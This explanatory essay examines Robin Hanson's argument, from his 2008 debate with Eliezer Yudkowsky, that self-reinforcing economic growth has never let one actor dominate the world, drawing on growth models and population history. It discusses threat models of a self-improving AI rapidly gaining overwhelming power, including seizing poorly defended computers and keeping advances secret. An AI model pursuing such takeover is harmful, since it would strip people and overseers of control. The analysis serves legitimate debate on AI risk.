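# Why Self-Reinforcing Economic Growth Has Not Produced a Single Dominant Actor

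## The claim, where it was made and what its terms mean

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that economic growth has been self-reinforcing for a very long time without letting anyone take over the world. Growth is self-reinforcing when some of what it yields goes into producing more of it. For example, a larger population has more inventors, some of their inventions raise harvests, and bigger harvests support a larger population. Such loops can seem to imply that whoever pulls ahead can reinvest the gains, pull further ahead, and end up owning or ruling everything, a worrying conclusion that Hanson thinks history contradicts.

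Hanson made the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI). Its most compact form is in Kaj Sotala's summary chapter of the book that collects their exchanges, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Sotala gives four examples on Hanson's behalf. More people come up with more innovations of every sort. Cheaper transport connects regions, so many industries can produce on a larger scale. Tougher equipment opens more land to farming, mining and settlement. Cheaper information storage lets businesses study, track and reward more of what they do. Sotala then states the claim: "None of this has historically led to a single entity taking over the world."

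The wording may be Sotala's or Hanson's. The book's editor warns that the summary contains quotations without quotation marks, and asks readers to credit its ideas to the debaters. Hanson certainly made a similar point at the time, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post *Recursion Magic* (2008). He wrote that many important innovations widen the range of things people can deliberately change, and that each addition opens further possibilities for growth. He asked why only changes to the design of minds should count as "recursive".

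Sotala states only half of each loop in the examples. More people make more inventions, for instance, but Sotala doesn't add that inventions lead to more people. The missing halves are easy to supply (wider markets help pay for better roads and ships, and new land helps pay for better tools), though it would take evidence to show how strong each effect was. The examples were part of a reply to Yudkowsky, who held that AI would be dangerous partly because it could improve the very thing that does the improving. Hanson replied that plenty of ordinary growth looks recursive too, and none of it ended in a takeover. One good counterexample is enough for that reply, but much more is needed to predict that the next loop will also leave the world without a single dominant actor.

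### The two debates

The written debate took place mostly in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky then shared, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. It was about "foom", a nickname for the idea that an AI might improve itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Both men thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century and expected its impact to have almost no precedent. According to Hanson, they also seemed to agree that long-term historical trends suggest something about the future, but not strongly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

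Hanson began with a thought experiment about a company. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes these improvements form a loop in which tools of type A help improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the loop is short and its links are strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, but such bursts usually run out. By Hanson's count, at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

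His imaginary firm, UberTool, believes it has found a set of tools that will do it again. It plans to spend millions on using these tools to improve one another rapidly. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements to itself and concentrates on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. It stays secret until its costs have fallen so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

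Yudkowsky answered that the firm would need an innovation in the same class as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He thought that farming set the standard too low. He would also distrust an UberTool firm that talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan would not act that way. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He offered the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real candidate for an UberTool, but he could recall no small team that had suddenly gained power this way.

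The important part of the plan is its secrecy. An ordinary toolmaker sells its best tools, so its customers, including some rivals, improve along with it. UberTool could run the same loop and differ only in who gets to use the resulting tools.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Their subject was an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become better than people at designing machines and so set off a run of ever more capable ones. The motion was that the first movers in such an event "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than those in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson made little of the result,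 saying that contrarians usually "win" such debates. The motion is more informative than the vote because it is comparative. Supporting it did not require expecting anyone to take over the world, and its opponents could still accept that the first farmers and industrialists gained a great deal from being first.

### Loops, actors and ideas

A *growth loop* is a chain of causes in which growth of one thing speeds growth of another, which in turn speeds growth of the first. Nothing follows from this about how fast the whole thing goes. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Hanson complained that the word "recursive" could mean either of two things: a loop of factors in which each encourages the next, or growth that accelerates. There are loops, he pointed out, that do not produce acceleration. (Yudkowsky had something narrower in mind, which he wrote out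 as a differential equation.)

*Accelerating growth* means that the percentage rate itself rises. An economy that doubles every 20 years grows exponentially at a steady rate of about 3.5% a year. One that doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, is accelerating. Hanson interprets history as showing that dozens of factors usually develop together, in several feedback loops at once, and that the combined result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. If he is right, the presence of a feedback loop is weak evidence of explosive growth.

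An *actor* is a unit that can decide and act as one, such as a firm, a state or a research project. Europe is not an actor, and neither are "the farmers" or "the rich". This restriction matters because much of this history consists of groups displacing other groups. Hanson wrote that farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming, and that the few groups that adopted the new way of life "won so big" that the others eventually converted or gave way. That was bad for the hunters, but nobody decided on behalf of all farmers, so the farmers' success is not an exception to the claim.

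The same restriction excludes Yudkowsky's preferred precedents. He counted two successful world takeovers in the planet's history, the origin of life and the arrival of human minds, and did not include farming or industry. Hanson accepted that the origin of life was about as one-sided as a contest can be, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. But a form of life cannot make decisions, and a species does not act as a single actor, so neither case is an example of one actor gaining control through economic growth. Both may be relevant to AI for other reasons.

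A *dominant actor* controls most of the world's output or can impose its will on all other actors combined. A firm with nine-tenths of the market for one product does not qualify, nor does an empire that its rivals could defeat if they combined. Yudkowsky mentioned one brief episode that comes close to meeting this definition, the supreme military advantage that atomic bombs gave the United States at the end of the Second World War. He contrasted it with computing, where he granted that people routinely used the tools to build better tools, yet no individual, group or country managed to compound an early lead into control of the world.

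Something is *nonrival* if many people can use it at once without using it up. Many farmers can use the same plough design at once, but only one can use a given plough, so the design is nonrival and the plough is rival. Yudkowsky raised the distinction in a comment on Hanson's list of factors that make a winner's lead larger or smaller. In principle, several actors can use one good design unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that seized poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs. Nonrival ideas are not always freely available. UberTool's tools would contain many of them, and its business plan consists largely of keeping them secret.

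### What the claim does not say

"No one actor took control", "the gains reached many people" and "people shared the gains equally" are three separate claims, and none follows from another. A single empire could rule the world while wages rose in every province. The gains from an invention could also stay with a few thousand families in rival states, none of which has power over the others.

Hanson treats inequality and control as separate questions in his forecasts. He expected that software copies of human brains might come before hand-coded AI, and he allowed that the leading developer might make many trillions in extra profit. He thought a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution. He still found it hard to see how the leader could get far enough ahead of its nearest competitors to take over the world. In 2013 he made a separate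 claim about equality, that over the transitions to humans, farming and industry the gains had spread "increasingly equally". A critic could use income figures to dispute that claim without challenging the one about control. Living standards show how far the gains reached, income shares show how equal they were, and control depends on what one actor could do against the wishes of all the others.

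A small actor becomes dominant only through *local growth*, which is growth that stays inside one actor while the rest of the world does not keep up. This is separate from how fast the actor grows. Suppose a firm produces 1 of the world's 100 units of output, then doubles its output ten times to reach 1,024 units. If the rest of the world also doubles ten times, world output reaches 102,400 units and the firm's share is still 1%. If the rest of the world doubles only five times, the firm's share rises to about 24%, and if the rest of the world does not grow at all, it rises to about 91%.

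In his closing remarks at Jane Street, Hanson said he was quite willing to believe in very fast growth for the world as a whole, and went on: "The issue is, how local will it be?" When he wrote up the debate a few days later, he gave "the key issue" as how chunky and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. The two questions are connected by *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. If the steps are large, whoever takes one first may be out of reach before anyone can copy it, whereas if there are thousands of small ones, a single actor is unlikely to find most of them. Lumpiness is therefore one possible cause of local growth, but a firm can also pull away because it is good at keeping secrets.

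### The argument in four premises

To get from Hanson's observation about the past to an expectation about the future takes four premises:

1. Past economic growth ran on growth loops.
2. None of those loops produced a dominant actor.
3. General features of innovation explain why, such as the way ideas leak and the way large advances depend on many small ones.
4. New growth loops will share those features.

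If all four hold, a new loop is unlikely to make one actor dominant. This is a reconstruction, and it is firmer than Hanson's own wording. He called the great transitions of the past a "useful, if weak" basis for expectations, and said he did not believe in any hidden law that would force future events to have the same causes.

Yudkowsky disputed little of the first half of the claim. He called cycles of reinvestment the heartbeat of the modern economy and fully conceded the example of computing. He mainly questioned whether the past is a guide at all. He thought a mind that rewrites its own workings would be a feedback loop without historical precedent, so whatever spread the gains from farming or computers might not spread the gains from such a mind.

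The premise about causes is the easiest to overlook, but the argument depends heavily on it. Without it, there are only four examples, all from one planet and far from independent of one another. Cheaper transport, for instance, also helps people reach new land. A sceptic could fairly say that the world was lucky. Or armies and alliances may have stopped would-be rulers whom economic forces alone would not have stopped, in which case the record would be a poor guide to any loop that started where such defences were weak.

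The premises need to be tested separately and in order. The first step is to check the economic history of each loop to see whether it existed and whether anyone came to dominate through it. The proposed explanation must then fit what economists have measured about how much of an invention's value its inventor keeps and how far leading firms outgrow their rivals. It must also account for empires and the first industrial nations, which are the hardest cases for it. Until this is done, it is unclear what a new loop would need to have in common with earlier ones for the explanation to apply.

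## When a growth loop favours one actor and when it lifts all

How long one actor takes to outgrow the rest of the world depends on how much faster it grows. If an actor has 1% of world output, the rest of the world produces 99 times as much. If the actor grows one percentage point a year faster, that ratio falls by about 1% a year. The actor reaches half of world output when the ratio falls to 1, which takes about 460 years (the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by 0.01). Getting from half to nine-tenths takes about another 220 years.

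The world's growth rate cancels out of the calculation, so only the gap between the actor's rate and the world's matters. A gap of five percentage points shortens the wait to 92 years and a gap of ten points to 46, but the actor has to sustain that gap the whole time.

In their debate book, Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss why nobody takes over the world by compound interest. Yudkowsky gives the example of the investor Warren Buffett, who had long earned a higher return than the economy at large. Once the record of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, was long enough to rule out luck, investors could in principle have put hundreds of billions of dollars into it. Instead, it grew mostly by reinvesting its own profits. This was a growth loop inside one actor with a lasting advantage, and it made Buffett very rich but brought him nowhere near control of the world's output.

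If growth rates stay steady, a modest advantage becomes a threat only over centuries. A faster takeover requires a gap that starts large or widens as the leader grows. Accelerating growth might widen the gap, which is why so much of the debate was about the word "recursive".

### Two meanings of "recursive"

Hanson had taken the word to mean a growth loop, whereas Yudkowsky meant a particular change to an equation. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he illustrates the change with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If the friend spends the $500, total earnings rise by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, but growth is still linear. If the friend reinvests the payments, and the payments on those payments, the total grows exponentially.

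In general terms, the spender's total depends only on how much time has passed:

y = F(t)

For the reinvestor, the total so far sets the speed at which more arrives:

dy/dt = F(y)

Yudkowsky's "adding a recursion" is the step from the first line to the second. If F is a straight line, y = mt, this step turns it into dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential growth. He also gave a test for whether a system has this property, which is whether a windfall speeds up its later growth. An extra $10,000 makes little long-run difference to someone who buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, but it makes a large difference to someone who invests half of any money they receive.

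His more extreme example starts from computers that double in speed every 18 months. Suppose the researchers who design them are themselves software running on the latest chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of research take only nine months by the calendar, and the 18 after that take four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky's smooth version is

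dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t)

Here y is the research time the researchers have lived through, t is calendar time and C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. Yudkowsky used this scenario to show how much the step can change the shape of a curve. He didn't think it would happen. Known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time, and he called the scenario unrealistic in several other ways.

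The step can also have a much milder effect. If dy/dt equals y raised to a power p, then y reaches infinity in finite time when p is above 1, grows exponentially when p is exactly 1, and grows at a falling percentage rate when p is below 1. Even when returns are sublinear (less than proportional), the recursive version can outgrow the original. Making y = √t recursive gives dy/dt = √y, whose solution rises roughly as t²/4 and soon overtakes √t. Yudkowsky therefore overstated the point when he told Hanson that the recursive version would be slower in such cases. But he was right that adding a recursion need not produce an explosion, because the solution still falls behind any exponential.

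*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* draws attention to a further condition that isn't obvious from the equations. Growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, falls rapidly towards zero. Some growth is faster than exponential but still never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the chip example, each cycle is shorter than the last because the researchers speed up along with the chips. A loop that runs through the birth and upbringing of children can't shorten its cycles in that way.

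Hanson answered that it was an open question which systems would behave like Yudkowsky's equation. He called the model "extremely stark" and complained that it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

Hanson's view that history's many loops add up to steady growth with rare jumps goes back to a paper he wrote ten years earlier, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998). In it he fitted two million years of estimated world output with a sum of four exponentials, and alternatively with a combination of three growth "modes" that he called hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested a new mode within a century, with output doubling in days. But three modes are few to generalise from, and other economists,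 notably Michael Kremer in his work on population, have described the same history with a smoothly accelerating curve.

### What it takes for ideas to breed ideas

Diminishing returns are the usual explanation for how an economy can be full of loops and still not accelerate. The standard equation for new ideas has two places for them. The economist Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, writes it as

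ΔA = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, ΔA is the number of new ones that people find in a given period, L is the number of people looking for them, and δ is a constant. The two exponents, λ (lambda) and φ (phi), largely determine how the stock of ideas grows.

The first parameter, λ, measures how the number of new ideas grows with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the ideas. If it is 0.5, doubling the ideas takes four times as many researchers, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The second, φ, measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. When φ is positive, existing ideas make new ones easier to find, as calculus did for physics. When it is negative, new ideas are harder to find because the easy ones have already been found. Jones allows both cases but assumes that φ is below 1.

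That assumption has a large effect, which is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A to get the percentage growth rate:

ΔA/A = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

With a fixed number of researchers, the denominator keeps rising as ideas accumulate, so the growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in ideas cuts the growth rate to a tenth. Growth slows despite the loop in which ideas help people find more ideas. To keep ideas growing steadily, the number of researchers has to grow too. In the long run, ideas then grow at roughly λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of researchers. With λ at 1, φ at 0.5 and 1% more researchers each year, ideas grow by about 2% a year.

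Growth can accelerate again if ideas also increase the number of researchers, for example by raising harvests. Suppose that 1% more ideas always supports 1% more researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, new ideas depend on A raised to the power λ + φ, and growth accelerates if the two exponents sum to more than 1. Values of 0.8 and 0.5 would be enough, although each by itself means diminishing returns. Hanson points out that many loops do not accelerate, but adding a second loop to one of them can still make growth accelerate.

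In Jones's simulation of the last 27,000 years, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the 20th century as in 25,000 BC. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and a larger share of output going to inventors accounts for 245. The help that existing ideas give to the search for new ones accounts for a factor of only 4. Jones tuned the model to match history, so these figures are not measurements, but they suggest that the loop from existing ideas to new ones was fairly weak until population and the rewards for inventors also grew.

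Hanson said that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky objected that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many people do not achieve what the same people would in a hundred times as many years. In this notation, he was in effect saying that λ may be well below 1 for extra researchers but not for faster ones. If so, a loop that speeds up researchers is stronger than one that adds more of them, even if both double the hours of research.

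The exponents also determine what happens to a head start. Suppose two actors keep everything secret and each improves according to dA/dt = √A, so that returns diminish. If one starts 10% ahead, its lead shrinks to about 0.3% by the time the other has grown a thousandfold, because each further percentage gain is harder for whoever is in front. If each instead improves in exact proportion to what it has, the lead stays at 10%. Even with complete secrecy, the leader's percentage lead over a rival with the same opportunities grows only if returns are more than proportional.

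### Two actors and a leak

In the opposite case, returns are strong enough for explosive growth, but some knowledge spreads to other actors. The following model is an invented illustration that comes from neither side of the debate, and its numbers are not estimates.

dA₁/dt = A₁(A₁ + sA₂)

dA₂/dt = A₂(A₂ + sA₁)

A₁ and A₂ stand for both what the two actors know and what they can produce. The part in brackets is an actor's percentage growth rate, which is its own knowledge plus the share s of the other's knowledge that leaks to it. Ideas are nonrival, so an actor keeps any knowledge that leaks to the other. Growth accelerates without limit for every value of s. The leader starts at 1.1 and the rival at 1.

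| Share that leaks (s) | Lead after the rival grows 10-fold | After 100-fold | After 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 to 1 | leader already infinite | leader already infinite |
| 0.5 | 1.23 to 1 | 1.59 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 to 1 | 1.10 to 1 | 1.10 to 1 |

If no knowledge leaks between the actors, a leader with a 10% head start reaches infinity when its rival has grown only 11-fold, so the leader's share of the total approaches 100%. If all knowledge leaks, both actors draw on the same pool and grow at the same percentage rate, so they reach infinity together and the leader stays 10% ahead. Growth accelerates for both actors in each case, so acceleration alone does not determine whether one becomes dominant.

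When the leak is partial, the lead widens, and it would widen without limit if growth went on forever. But real growth runs into limits, so the outcome depends on how far the lead widens before then. At s = 0.5, the lead reaches 2 to 1 after the rival has grown about 300-fold, which is roughly the total growth in one of Hanson's past growth modes. At s = 0.9, the rival would have to grow about 25 million billion-fold before the lead reached 2 to 1.

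Having only two actors makes life easy for the leader, since there is just one outside source of ideas for the rival to draw on. Suppose instead that there are 100 actors, with one 10% ahead of 99 equals, and that each gains the share s of what every other actor knows. With half of all knowledge leaking, the lead after a thousandfold growth of the others is about 1.11 to 1, compared with 2.9 to 1 when there were only two. Even a leak of one-tenth holds it to about 1.19 to 1. Small leaks from many places add up to a pool much larger than anything the leader has at home. (If nothing leaks at all, the number of rivals makes no difference and the leader still wins outright.)

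This depends on the 99 knowing different things. If they all make the same discoveries, the pool of outside knowledge is much smaller than it looks. The model also leaves out conquest, and it doesn't allow for copying being easier than inventing, which would let followers gain on the leader instead of just keeping pace. Economists have tried to measure how much knowledge leaks in practice.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that a single winner in AI is unlikely if projects share their algorithms or openly license them for a fee, because others can then build a cutting-edge system whenever doing so is profitable. If the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, the leader could at some point have a substantial advantage over its nearest rival. An inventor who licenses an algorithm can therefore profit from sharing it and still lose the chance to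 get far ahead of rivals.

### Where the loop closes

Yudkowsky had made much the same point about a small team in a large world when he explained why Engelbart's group could not have taken over by building tools in secret. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, he wrote, a 50% improvement in its own work becomes a 0.5% improvement overall, because the other 99% still arrives from outside at the same speed. He thought such a small gain would easily get lost in the noise, since companies and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their own scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way.

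A growth loop needs each round of improvement to produce the next, and a small first round makes this much harder. Yudkowsky's example of a loop that fades is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster. The extra speed lets it find a few more savings, which bring the total to 24%, then to 24.8%, but never past 25%, because each round yields only a fifth of the gain before it. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where a chain reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to slightly more than one further neutron and fades if it leads to slightly less. Physicists call this number k, and for the compiler it is far below 1.

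A team that makes 1% of its own progress has a low k for a similar reason. Its improvements don't affect most of what drives its progress, as if only 1% of the uranium could take part in the chain reaction. The world as a whole has no outside sources of progress. A loop can therefore have a k above 1 for the world and far below 1 for every participant, so that the world economy takes off but no participant can take off alone.

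Chip-making was the debaters' best real example of a growth loop, and Yudkowsky may have underrated how strong the loop is. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years in the past, or could use ones from ten years in the future, the 18-month doubling time would change by only about a month. A commenter under *Sustained Strong Recursion* who had worked in process engineering at Intel disagreed. Chip designers rely heavily on simulation, and the commenter thought that progress was close to proportional to computing power, although shrinking transistors also takes many physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known they depended so much on simulating the physics.

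Much of even a strong loop of this kind runs through Intel's customers and suppliers. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, pointed out that Intel's chips help people all over the world write software and design other components, which Intel's engineers then use. Intel's competitors can buy the same chips and software. Intel could keep its best chips for its own engineers, as UberTool would, but it would then lose both the sales that pay for its factories and whatever its customers would have invented with the chips.

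An actor could try to bring more of the loop in-house. Yudkowsky argued that the more of its own inputs a group makes, the more parts of its production its improvements can reach. Engelbart had to buy hardware from one company and electricity from another, and better software in his laboratory improved neither. Yudkowsky thought that advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, might one day let a group produce its own energy and materials and compound its gains apart from the world economy. Hanson replied that there is no general law that production becomes increasingly local. Large central plants are often cheaper, and how local production becomes depends on transport costs, politics and many other factors.

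Self-sufficiency also becomes harder as the outside world grows. A team that buys its chips benefits from everything the chip industry learns, and so do its rivals. If it builds its own chip factory, it can keep what it learns there to itself, but its own staff must match the progress of a whole industry. A team that makes 1% of the progress it uses would have to replace the other 99% just to keep pace with the rest of the world.

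## Population growth and the supply of ideas

The first of Hanson's four loops is that more people come up with more innovations. It is the oldest of the four, and economists have modelled it in detail. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) derives it from assumptions about harvests, births and inventions.

Harvests come first. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land T:

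Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Land is fixed, so Kremer sets it to 1. The exponent α is below 1, so each additional person adds less to output than the one before. Income per person is A / p^(1−α), which rises with technology (A) and falls with population (p).

The assumption about births comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level, ȳ, and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles where income equals ȳ:

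p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If 1−α is a third, a 1% improvement in technology ends up feeding about 3% more people, each as poor as before.

Inventions depend on the number of heads. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and because ideas are nonrival, all of them can use the results. Kremer makes technology's growth rate proportional to population, with g standing for each person's productivity as an inventor:

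ΔA/A = g × p

Since population follows technology, its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times as large:

Δp/p = g/(1−α) × p

A population of 200 million thus grows at twice the percentage rate of a population of 100 million. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so mathematically the population becomes infinite at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke.

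Kremer's equation for inventions sets both exponents of the idea-production equation to 1. This is a strong assumption, and the loop would also work under a much weaker one. If existing ideas gave no help in finding new ones, the growth rate would still rise with the two-thirds power of population (with land's share of output, 1−α, at one third), so a population eight times larger would grow four times as fast. This is because land's share is small enough that a modest improvement in technique feeds many more potential inventors.

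Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, over which world population rose from about 125,000 to 5.3 billion. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and very small populations hardly grew, as the equation requires. Excluding data from before 200 BC made little difference. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. The pattern did not hold after the 1960s, when growth began to slow even though population was still rising.

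### Regions that the sea cut off

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The separated populations had almost no contact until European ships reconnected them from around 1500. If Kremer is right, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have ended up with better technology and denser populations. His figures for about 1500 are below, with the densities his simple equation predicts when fitted to Eurasia and Africa.

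| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | (tuned to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | none given |

(Kremer gives Flinders Island 680 square kilometres in his text and ten times that in his table. It comes last either way.)

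Technology followed the same order. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians came next and were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the chance of five regions falling into this order at random at 1 in 120.

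The long separation of Eurasia and Africa from the Americas and Australia is history's best test of leakage. Over thousands of years, a useful technique could spread through most of a connected region, but it could hardly ever cross the open sea. If all regions started with the same population density, as Kremer assumes, Eurasia and Africa began with 2.2 times as many people as the Americas and had 29 times as many by 1500. Their lead over Australia grew from 11 to 1 to about 2,000 to 1. Several loops that accelerate without sharing anything should produce runaway gaps like these. The gaps were also wide enough that contact often ended in conquest.

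Inside the connected region, by contrast, China's population lead over Europe stayed small. Kremer's appendix gives China 42 million people and Europe 26 million in 200 BC, a ratio of 1.6. By 1500 the figures were 110 million and 81 million, a ratio of 1.4. If each had relied only on its own ideas, with equally inventive people, Kremer's equation would have sent China's population to infinity before Europe's reached 70 million. Wars and plagues also affected these numbers, so shared ideas need not be the only reason the lead stayed small, but two isolated regions could not have stayed so close under Kremer's model. He makes the same point about modern countries, noting that Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because it can use technology that others invented.

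Five regions are still a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. For example, over half of Australia is desert. The equation underpredicts the Americas by a factor of about six, and it matches Eurasia and Africa only if inventors are about six times as productive as in Kremer's regression on world data. His figure for the Americas is also at the low end of a wide range. Higher estimates would not change the order of the regions, but they would shrink the gap between the Americas and Eurasia and Africa.

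Tasmania is the most disputed case. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review that argues against any general decline there, since Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making canoes, clothes and more complex stone tools. The paper also describes an experiment in which successive "generations" of participants built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes improved only when participants saw one predecessor's work, perhaps because more examples overloaded people's memories. An experiment with paper planes is weak evidence about whole continents, but it counts against the idea that a larger group always improves faster.

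Other tests have supported Kremer. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compares 40 small farming and herding groups and finds that the larger ones had more kinds of tools for getting food, and more complex ones. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in their total number of parts. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* and tool repertoires reviews findings on both sides and notes that the link may be stronger among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. If so, the comparison between the Old World and the Americas is more trustworthy than the one between Australia and Tasmania.

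### Where the gains went

This loop operated in large farming states for thousands of years, but no ruler became dominant through it. Part of the explanation is that population growth absorbed the gains. According to Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*, better techniques and better land made some societies more densely populated than others but raised living standards only temporarily. He cites supporting tests across countries from AD 1 to 1500, and for 17 countries from 900 to 1870. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated average world income per person at $467 a year in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars, and bare subsistence at about $400. With incomes so close to subsistence, rulers could collect little tax per person.

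But a ruler can also get richer by having more subjects. A king whose peasants learned a better way to grow rice would eventually have more peasants, and so more taxes and more soldiers. To gain on his neighbours this way, he would have had to keep the technique from them for a very long time. At the world's average rate of 0.073% a year, a population grows by about 2% in a thirty-year reign and takes some 950 years to double. Disasters could easily undo that growth. China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million in the century of the Mongol conquests, which cancelled about four centuries of growth at the average rate.

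Kremer used world population for his main test because techniques such as making fire, forging iron tools and taming dogs could spread between regions over the long periods he studied. Narrow seas delayed this spread but did not stop it. Britain lost its land bridge around 5500 BC and fell behind the continent, but farming arrived around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Immigrants brought both, so although the island caught up, its earlier inhabitants may not have.

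The most populous places did not stay ahead either. By Kremer's figures, China had 28% of the world's people in 200 BC, 26% in 1500 and a peak of about 37% in 1800, by which time Britain was industrialising. China was not always one state, so the share under a single ruler was often smaller. Kremer suggests that poverty may make people less inventive, in which case a crowded country could produce fewer ideas than a smaller, richer one. He also notes that a country can keep its own families small and use inventions from countries with larger ones. A country seeking dominance through population growth would therefore have to feed its inventors while its rivals got many of the inventions.

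### Did growth really accelerate?

No population counts exist for 5000 BC, and in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also fitted a curve to only the population data up to 1700, which left out the industrial era. The exponent linking the growth rate to population was somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5, where zero means ordinary exponential growth, so the growth rate did not clearly rise with population. Garfinkel thinks a single jump in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution is at least as plausible as acceleration throughout history.

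The evidence for early acceleration in population growth depends a good deal on how many people were alive in AD 1. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the question with Garfinkel, calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same steady rate implies a hundredfold increase beforehand, which is far more believable. Kremer's data show about a fortyfold increase. Christiano accepted that the data for this period were probably too poor to settle the matter. He still favoured continuous, noisy acceleration because it is the simpler model and growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better.

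The economist David Roodman had already tried to allow for bad data in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He also objects that Kremer's statistics treat the random shocks in each period as independent, although a plague in one century alters growth in all later ones. His own model lets shocks carry forward and makes the growth rate of world output proportional to output raised to a power B. Kremer's simple equation corresponds to a B of 1, but any B above zero gives accelerating growth. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which is within the range equivalent to 0.5 to 0.75 given in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*. When he lowered every figure by its estimated margin of error, and then raised every figure by it, B only moved between 0.49 and 0.62.

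This supports acceleration over the whole 12,000 years, but it is weaker evidence for the years before 1500 because the estimate includes the industrial era. Roodman's model also predicts that era poorly. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, he fits the model to data up to 1700 and simulates later output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and in similar exercises for 1870 and 1913 it was also above the 90th percentile. He concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, which is close to what Garfinkel suspected.

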